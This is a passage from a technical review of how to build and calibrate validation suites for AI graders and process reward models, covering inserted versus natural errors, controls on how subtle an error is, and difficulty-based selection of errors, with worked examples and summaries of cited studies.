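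The most likely reason this detector did so much better than the Berkeley models is that people made the natural errors it had to catch. One reviewer, for instance, wrote that a method minimised a quantity that the paper set out to maximise. Qwen3-32B has no particular tendency to make that mistake, and it could check the claim against the paper's text. In the Berkeley study, the natural errors came from a near copy of the model that had to catch them. This supports the idea that shared weaknesses cause the trouble, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it, including that Qwen3-32B is more than twenty times as large as the Berkeley models.

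### Verifiers and repair agents trained on different errors

Some verifiers, called process reward models, score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Developers use them to pick the best of several solutions, guide a model as it works, or supply rewards in training. Training these verifiers requires many examples of wrong steps, which developers can either insert themselves or collect from sampled solutions.

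Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, used only inserted errors. They started from chains of formal logic that a program had verified, changed one step, and confirmed that the new conclusion did not follow from the steps before it. They then recomputed the rest of the chain as if the wrong step were true, so that the error had realistic consequences. Finally, they translated everything into ordinary language.

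In a test on natural errors, a model wrote eight solutions to each logic problem and the verifier chose one. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 0.528 before the verifier was trained to 0.591 after. With Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 0.567 to 0.615. The best alternatives, which had other specialised training, scored 0.575 and 0.610, so training on inserted errors was at least competitive.

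Finding the first error in real mathematical solutions was much harder. On the ProcessBench benchmark, the F1 score rose from 4.1 out of 100 for the untrained Llama to 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. But the verifier was trained on inserted errors in logic and tested on natural errors in mathematics, so the low scores could be due to the change of subject, the change in the type of error, or both.

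A fixed set of inserted errors may also become too easy as the verifier improves. For *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B against each other. One copy altered correct steps in mathematical solutions, and the other, the verifier, judged them. The first copy gained a point when the verifier accepted an error, got nothing when the verifier caught it, and lost a point when the altered step was still correct. The inserted errors therefore shifted towards ones the verifier was likely to miss.

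They then used the verifier to guide other models on new problems. With GPT-OSS-120B as the solver, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 83.0%, compared with 81.7% when the verifier was trained on steps from sampled solutions. The two verifiers were practically equal on the benchmark most like the training data (91.4% and 91.6%), and the new one had its largest advantage on olympiad problems (89.4% and 84.3%). This suggests that inserted errors can be as useful for training as sampled ones if they get harder to detect as the verifier improves. The evidence is indirect, however, because solver accuracy doesn't measure how many natural errors the verifier caught. Some of the inserted "errors" may also have been harmless, because a program judged each altered step by comparing its wording, numbers and operations with a reference solution.

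*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) took a later step from a solution and presented it as the next one. In a quadratic equation, for example, the final root might appear before the working that leads to it. The paper avoided altered steps because they might contain superficial traces that a verifier could exploit. A step taken from later in the same solution has no signs of editing and may even be true, but it comes too early.

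The verifier's detection rate for wrong steps rose from 31% to 53% with these examples, matched pairs of right and wrong steps, and a training schedule that went from easy pairs to hard ones. Its false alarm rate also rose, from 4% to 13%. Agrawal and colleagues did not train a verifier on altered steps for comparison, so they did not test their concern about traces.

The fairest comparison of two ways of making errors comes from work on repairing bugs rather than detecting them. For *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 break working software in two ways. In the first, they told it to introduce a subtle bug. In the second, they told it to add a new feature and kept any version that accidentally broke an existing test. If nothing broke, Claude had to keep changing the code until something did, so the bugs from the second method are elicited errors.

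The researchers then trained copies of the same 32-billion-parameter model on about 1,200 more examples of successful repairs, of either deliberate or accidental bugs. Before this extra training, the model fixed 49.9% of 500 real bugs. It still fixed 49.9% after training on deliberate bugs, and 51.9% after training on accidental ones, a difference of only about ten bugs, averaged over three runs. When the researchers repeated the accidental-bug training with a 14-billion-parameter model, its score fell slightly, from 41.1% to 40.4%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that accidental errors make better training data.

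The accidental bugs were harder for strong models to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41% of them and 55% of the deliberate ones, and GPT-5 fixed 53% and 68%. GPT-4o did slightly better on the accidental bugs, at 19% against 13%. But the changes that caused the accidental bugs were about ten times as long and affected three times as many files, which could explain much of the difficulty. Sonwane and colleagues found that the accidental bugs resembled real ones more closely in type, but the deliberate bugs were much closer to real ones in length.

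### When nobody trains the grader on the suite

These results apply less directly to most developers who build a validation suite, because they use it only for testing. Unlike the Berkeley models, an ordinary grader hasn't trained on thousands of inserted errors, so the gap between its detection rates on inserted and natural errors could be far smaller than 94% versus 8%. The gap was far smaller in Mahmud's tests on hardware code.

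Successful transfer doesn't prove that a suite is realistic either. Training on easy errors can improve a model's performance on hard ones and still leave it much worse at those than at the easy ones. Lin and colleagues' detector shows that a model can learn something useful about real reviews from inserted errors, but not that a grader's detection rate will be the same on altered reviews as on real ones.

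The Berkeley study's one direct lesson for suite builders is that matching the list of inserted errors to the list of natural ones isn't enough. A developer might collect the policy's mistakes, confirm that the inserting program can reproduce every one, and still insert them where the grader would never have gone wrong. The risk is greatest when the grader and the policy belong to the same model family or learned from similar data.

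Suppose a grader detects 90% of errors on points that it would get right itself, but only 30% of errors on points where it would make the same mistake. The inserted errors replace statements that the policy got right, and the grader would go wrong on only 5% of those. Its detection rate on the suite is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%

The policy's natural errors are on harder points, and the grader would make the same mistake on 30% of them:

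0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 30% = 72%

A larger grader should share fewer of the policy's mistakes, but size alone doesn't guarantee it. The developer can check by giving the grader the questions the policy got wrong, without the policy's answers, and counting how often the grader makes the same mistakes. If the grader often repeats them, the developer can add those natural errors to the suite and report their detection rate separately, or try a grader from another model family.

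Developers who do train a grader on inserted errors should test it before and after on natural errors and on sound answers.

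## Controlling how subtle an error is

A validation suite needs errors of several known difficulties. The developer can't tell candidate graders apart if they all score close to 100% because every error is easy, or close to zero because every error is nearly impossible to notice. A developer can try to set the difficulty in advance, for example by choosing the size or type of the edit, or can insert many errors and keep those that graders miss. There is good evidence that some of these controls affect how often graders catch errors, but very little evidence for others.

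### Size of the edit

The most obvious way to make an error subtler is to make it smaller. The leap-year answer could say that a year lasts 365.2442 days instead of 365.2422, which is harder to notice than saying it lasts 36.5. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) sets the size of an edit with a single number, s. In one kind of edit, s is the share of sentences that a program cuts from the end of an answer. In another, it is the chance that the program moves a sentence. KC tested a small judge with s at 0.3 and 0.6, on ten answers in each of four languages, but reported the two settings together, so the results don't show whether a larger s made the damage easier to detect. A larger s also doesn't always mean more damage, because by the paper's formula, the edit that pads an answer with repetition adds one sentence at both settings.

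Taşaltı and colleagues did report results by size. When they changed one number in the working of a mathematical solution, the judges accepted 86% to 100% of the altered copies, however large the change. When only the final answer was wrong, size again made little difference. It mattered when the same wrong value appeared throughout the solution:

| Judge | Accepted if the wrong value was within 1% of the right one | Accepted if it was more than double |
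|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 34% | 9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 71% | 26% |
| R1-distill | 69% | 49% |

A likely reason is that nothing else in these solutions contradicted the wrong value, so the judges had to rely on whether it looked plausible. If the final answer disagrees with the working, a judge can see the mismatch whatever its size.

Another approach is to change more facts. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), made four increasingly wrong versions of each of 100 answers. Scores fell as errors accumulated, with a rank correlation between error level and score of −0.70 to −0.86 for six language-model judges and about −0.95 for methods that check an answer claim by claim. But adding errors doesn't make any one of them less subtle. If a grader catches each error with probability $d$, independently of the others, it catches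 at least one of $k$ errors with probability $1-(1-d)^k$. A grader that catches 30% of single errors would therefore reject 76% of answers with four.

The steps between levels can also be very uneven. One question asks from whom the United States won its independence. The mildest version moves the Declaration of Independence to 5 August 1776 but still says that Congress voted "two days earlier, on July 2", so a grader can spot the contradiction without knowing any history. The next two versions contain more errors but still correctly name Britain, and only the last names Spain. Gharsallah and colleagues warn that their method doesn't guarantee equal steps from one question to the next.

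A longer false passage can be harder to detect than a shorter one. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) inserted contradictions into sets of encyclopedia passages and asked four models, all now old, whether each set contradicted itself. Llama 3.3 70B detected 61.8% of the contradictions when the inserted text had at most 50 words, but 53.4% when it had 151 to 200.

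The amount of changed wording is also a poor guide to how much an edit matters. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, rated edits to multiple-choice questions and to models' reasoning about them on this scale:

| Strength | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves the meaning or the line of reasoning intact |
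| 1 | Might disturb the reasoning, but doesn't remove support for an answer |
| 2 | Clearly weakens or removes support for an answer |
| 3 | Moves support from one listed answer to another |

One person rated 96 altered questions and 96 altered pieces of reasoning, and a second person independently rated some of them. They agreed well on the questions (a kappa of 0.855) and less well on the reasoning (0.649), and differed mostly over levels 1 and 2. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same scale, produced ratings that correlated at about 0.89 with the first person's. A standard measure of how far apart two texts are in meaning had almost no correlation with those ratings. Calling bacon a vegetable, for instance, changes the meaning a lot but makes no difference to a question that doesn't depend on what bacon is.

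Le and colleagues then used Gemini to rate the strength of the edits in an existing collection, where a language model had put a mistake into one step of each explanation. More than half of the edits were rated 0 or 1. Simply asking a model to add mistakes may therefore produce many that hardly matter.

Strength in this sense is closer to severity than to subtlety. The study tested whether models changed their own answers after an edit, and they generally did so more often as strength rose. It did not test whether a grader notices strong edits more easily. The ratings are still useful for discarding edits that change nothing important.

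### Type of error

The evidence that the type of error affects detection is much better. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short moral scenario and a model's explanation of why the behaviour was or wasn't acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and others had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. People reported an error in 39.4% of the explanations with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so their detection rate for missing steps was only 24 percentage points above their false alarm rate, compared with 54 for contradictions.

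Six models also detected fewer omissions (30% to 68%) than contradictions (70% to 94%). Park and colleagues then had a model check 50 explanations of each type five times. It caught every contradiction all five times, but caught only 42% of the omissions even once. Its average detection rate for omissions was 28.4%, so if they had all been equally hard, it would have caught about 81% of them at least once in five tries. Instead, it missed most of them every time and caught the others in most tries, which shows that omissions alone can cover a wide range of difficulty.

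The instructions mattered almost as much as the type of error. Detection of omissions rose from 31% with a general request to look for errors to 79% with a list of error types to consider, while the false alarm rate was 20% in both cases. Instructions aimed at omissions raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. An error that is subtle for a grader with one prompt may therefore be easy to detect for the same grader with another, so a developer who records an item's difficulty should also record the prompt.

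A developer can make an omission harder to detect by leaving traces of the missing fact. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on medical notes. The best design scored the incomplete note below the complete one 69% of the time when no trace of the fact remained, 61% when a fragment remained, and 53%, close to chance, when the note still stated the fact elsewhere. In a smaller comparison that removed the same fact to different degrees, the difference was in the same direction but could easily be due to chance.

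Omissions aren't always harder for people to catch than incorrect statements. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing draft messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of each kind of error. Developers also can't freely add omissions to make a suite harder, because the suite's mix of errors should resemble the policy's.

Changing the tone may be an easier way to control subtlety because it doesn't change the error. In the study of moral explanations, people reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording and 40.5% of those with confident wording. These averages appear to include the sound explanations, so part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms. Either way, the clean control should have the same tone as the flawed variant.

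### Distance from the evidence

The little evidence available doesn't suggest that an error is harder to detect when the passage that exposes it is far away. Gokul and colleagues placed contradictory documents either close together or far apart in a longer list. Most models detected the contradictions about as well or slightly better when the documents were far apart. Claude 3 Sonnet did 18.8 percentage points better, but the difference shrank to 0.7 when it was prompted to think step by step. The models also found contradictions between two documents much more often than contradictions within one.

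Position in the text may matter more than distance. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which divides financial documents into three parts, models found errors most often in the last part, less often in the first and least often in the middle. Taşaltı and colleagues found that moving a wrong number within the middle of a solution changed the judges' acceptance rate by at most three percentage points. However, the judges missed nearly all of those errors, so the test could show little effect of position.

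The grader's access to the evidence has a much larger effect. Ghafouri compared judges given only a clinical agent's actions with judges also given the hospital system's replies. For misreported clinical values, the replies raised the difference between the detection and false alarm rates by 64 percentage points. Adding the agent's own reasoning then lowered detection of these errors by 18 points, perhaps because the reasoning often repeated the wrong value. Hiding evidence is a poor way to make a suite harder, though, because the grader should get the same material in testing as in training.

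### Whether the final answer stays right

In mathematics, an error can go almost entirely unnoticed if the final answer is still right. Taşaltı and colleagues audited 720 solutions and found that a wrong number in the working made no measurable difference to the judges' assessments, while a wrong final answer led the two larger judges to reject most solutions.

Part of this contrast may come from harmless changes to the working. Taşaltı and colleagues cite a study by Sun and colleagues that used solutions with invalid reasoning but valid answers. The leading models accepted up to half of these solutions as flawless, which is still a high rate but well below the 92% to 98% in the audit.

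Errors that change the final answer can also be harder to detect than errors that don't. When Ghafouri's judges saw the full clinical record, their detection rate exceeded their false alarm rate by 81 percentage points for errors that left the final answer unchanged and by 59 for errors that changed it. The type of error probably explains this, because more than half of the errors that changed the answer were misreported values, which were the hardest for the judges to detect. To measure the effect of changing the final answer alone, a developer would have to keep the type of error the same.

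### Whether graders notice harmful errors more often

If graders reliably noticed the most harmful errors, a test suite could concentrate on the minor ones. Ghafouri tested this by giving each clinical error one of four levels of potential harm, from no plausible effect on the patient to permanent injury or death. The graders did 16 percentage points better on errors at the highest level. But only 12 of the 416 errors were at that level, and nine of them were wrong doses, which graders detect well anyway, so the result is better evidence about doses than about harm. The levels were also assigned by rules, and no clinician reviewed them.

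Fox and colleagues found a similar but modest pattern for omissions. Their best judge design ranked the complete note higher in 68% of cases when the missing fact was critical and in 57% when it was peripheral. The other seven designs showed no such pattern. Gokul and colleagues also found that most models noticed contradictions of important statements more often than contradictions of minor ones. But the medical rubrics that Farrow and colleagues tested were especially bad at detecting wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds, errors that clinicians considered dangerous. Developers therefore can't infer how easy an error is to detect from how serious it is.

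### Keeping the errors that graders miss

A developer can insert many errors and keep those that a reference grader misses, instead of predicting which will be hard to spot. This worked in the image-caption study, where removing the errors that GPT-5.2 could spot also lowered the score of Qwen3-VL-8B, which was not used to select the errors.

The selection rule needs care, however. Suppose a grader catches an error with probability $q$ each time it reads the answer. It misses the error at least once in three independent tries with probability

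$$1-q^3$$

OpenAI asked its contractors to meet this standard when they inserted bugs. The table shows the standard applied to 1,000 invented errors, along with a stricter rule that keeps an error only if the grader misses it all three times.

| Catch rate $q$ | Errors inserted | Chance of at least one miss in three | Kept after at least one miss | Kept after three misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 3% | 18 | 0 |
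| 90% | 300 | 27% | 81 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 88% | 88 | 13 |
| All | 1,000 | | 187 | 13 |

The looser rule removes most of the very easy errors, but more than half of the 187 it keeps are still errors the grader catches at least nine times in ten.

These errors will also look easier when the developer tests the same grader again. During selection, the grader caught the 187 errors in 54% of its tries. On a fresh try, it would catch 72% of them. The rate rises because some errors got into the suite through chance misses that don't repeat, not because the grader improved. Under the stricter rule, the rate rises even more, from 0% during selection to about 51% afterwards. A developer should therefore use one set of gradings to select the errors and a new set to measure how hard they are.

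The number of easy errors that survive by chance depends on how consistent the grader is. In the mathematical audit, R1-distill gave conflicting verdicts on 22% of the unaltered solutions that it judged three times, compared with 2% for Qwen3.6. A grader as inconsistent as R1-distill would let many more easy errors through. If the grader's settings remove all randomness, three tries are no better than one.

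### One grader's blind spots

Selecting errors with a single grader also makes comparisons between graders misleading. Suppose graders A and B each consistently miss 100 of 1,000 errors, and their misses are unrelated. By chance, they will both miss about 10. A suite made of A's 100 misses will show a detection rate of 0% for A and about 90% for B, although the two are equally good. It will also leave out about 90 of the 100 errors that B misses. If the developer then chooses B, the suite will contain very little evidence of what could go wrong in training.

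Using several graders helps, but less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. When Ghafouri combined six judges, the difference between the detection and false alarm rates rose only from 81 to 85 percentage points, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even though the two kinds of judge came from different companies. The three best models on RuVerBench, by contrast, shared few of their errors, so the overlap varies widely from task to task.

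Running one grader several times is no substitute for using different graders. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined majority votes among repeated runs of the same grader. Predictions of the vote's accuracy were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points when they treated the runs as independent, and by less than one point when they allowed for shared errors.

Selection also changes the mix of errors. In Ghafouri's suite, most judges missed 18 of the errors at the two highest levels of harm, and all 18 were misreported values. A developer who kept only those would have a hard suite with a single type of error.

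### Calibrating a suite by difficulty

A developer can measure how hard each error is to detect and keep some at every level of difficulty, rather than discarding the easy ones. The studies described here cover most steps of this procedure, but none includes all of them.

1. Choose several reference graders from different model families, and leave out the grader under test.
2. Have each reference grader judge every flawed variant and clean control about ten times. Count an error as caught only if the grader marks the answer down for the intended reason.
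3. Average the graders' catch rates for each error, and sort the errors into a few broad bands.
4. Have experts rate the severity of each error on a written scale, without seeing its catch rate.
5. Run the grader under test, and report its detection rate for each band and severity next to its false alarm rate.

The bands should be broad because the estimates are rough. For an error that a grader catches half the time, ten gradings give a standard error of 16 percentage points. Four graders with ten gradings each reduce it to 8, but this covers only chance variation in those four graders, not how a different grader would do. If a reference grader compares two answers, the developer must also show it the answers in both orders. One Mistral judge in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) picked the better answer 96.7% of the time when that answer came first and 26.5% when it came second.

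The written severity scale matters too. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of facts in medical notes without a written scale, the models agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.177). With a written scale, two models reached 0.662, although these were different models grading a different set of facts. A clinician with no part in the study later used the scale on 12 findings and gave the same grade for nine and a grade one step away for the other three.

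The final report might look like this invented example, with 60 minor errors, 40 serious errors and 100 clean controls in each band:

| Share of reference gradings that caught the error | Minor errors detected | Serious errors detected | False alarms on matching controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 95% | 95% | 3% |
| 50% to 90% | 75% | 65% | 6% |
| 10% to 50% | 40% | 25% | 11% |
| Under 10% | 10% | 10% | 12% |

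The grader's overall detection rate is 52.5%, but this figure depends on the developer's decision to put the same number of errors in each band, so the separate rows are more informative. In the bottom row, the grader flags sound answers slightly more often than flawed ones, so there is no sign that it can detect those errors. In the row above, it detects fewer serious errors than minor ones, though with only 40 serious errors this could be chance.

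The false alarm column matters even for the most harmful errors. When Ghafouri's judges saw only the agent's actions, they caught all of these errors but also flagged about 40% of the correct runs.

The developer can also use the bands to estimate what share of the policy's own errors a grader would detect. To do this, the developer has the same reference graders judge a random sample of those errors and sorts them into the bands. If 40% are in the easiest band, 30% in the next, 20% in the third and 10% in the hardest, the grader in the example would detect about 67% of them. This assumes that the policy's errors in each band are as hard for this grader as the inserted ones. The assumption is safer for bands than for broad types of error, because the reference graders have measured the difficulty of both the policy's errors and the inserted ones. It can still fail if the grader under test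 shares more of the policy's weaknesses than the reference graders do.

### Where an error stops being an error

Errors can only get so subtle before experts stop agreeing that the answer is wrong. Gokul and colleagues reached this point with contradictions that depend on three documents. In one example, the first document says that the Smiths always take winter holidays in the tropics, the second that they enjoy skiing every winter, and the third that they take only one holiday a year, always in winter. These statements are meant to conflict, but a family that lives near a ski slope could easily ski every winter without taking a second holiday. Annotators saw a conflict in only 17 of 40 such examples.

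People saw a contradiction in 84 of 100 simpler examples, and the researchers confirmed that the other 16 were contradictory too. A difficult suite needs errors like those 16, which people overlook but can verify afterwards, unlike the Smiths' holidays example, which still isn't a contradiction after someone explains it.

Omissions raise the same problem. Park and colleagues suggest that some people may have overlooked missing steps because the steps seemed too obvious to mention. If so, leaving them out was not necessarily a mistake. A rubric can settle some of these cases by stating which steps an answer must include.

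Selecting for difficulty makes the problem worse, because a harmless change looks just like a very subtle error. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 inserted errors are harmless, the same share of wrong labels that remained in *FormalRx* after filtering, and that the grader flags each of these 5% of the time. The rule that keeps anything missed at least once in three tries will keep all 20, along with about 183 genuine errors, which raises the share of wrong labels from 2% to 10%. The rule that requires three misses will keep about 17 harmless changes and only 13 genuine errors, so more than half of its labels will be wrong.

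Experts should therefore recheck the labels after selection, including every item in the hardest band. If they still disagree after seeing the evidence, the item shouldn't count towards either the detection rate or the false alarm rate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives disagreement among human raters as one possible reason its judges seemed to make the same mistakes.
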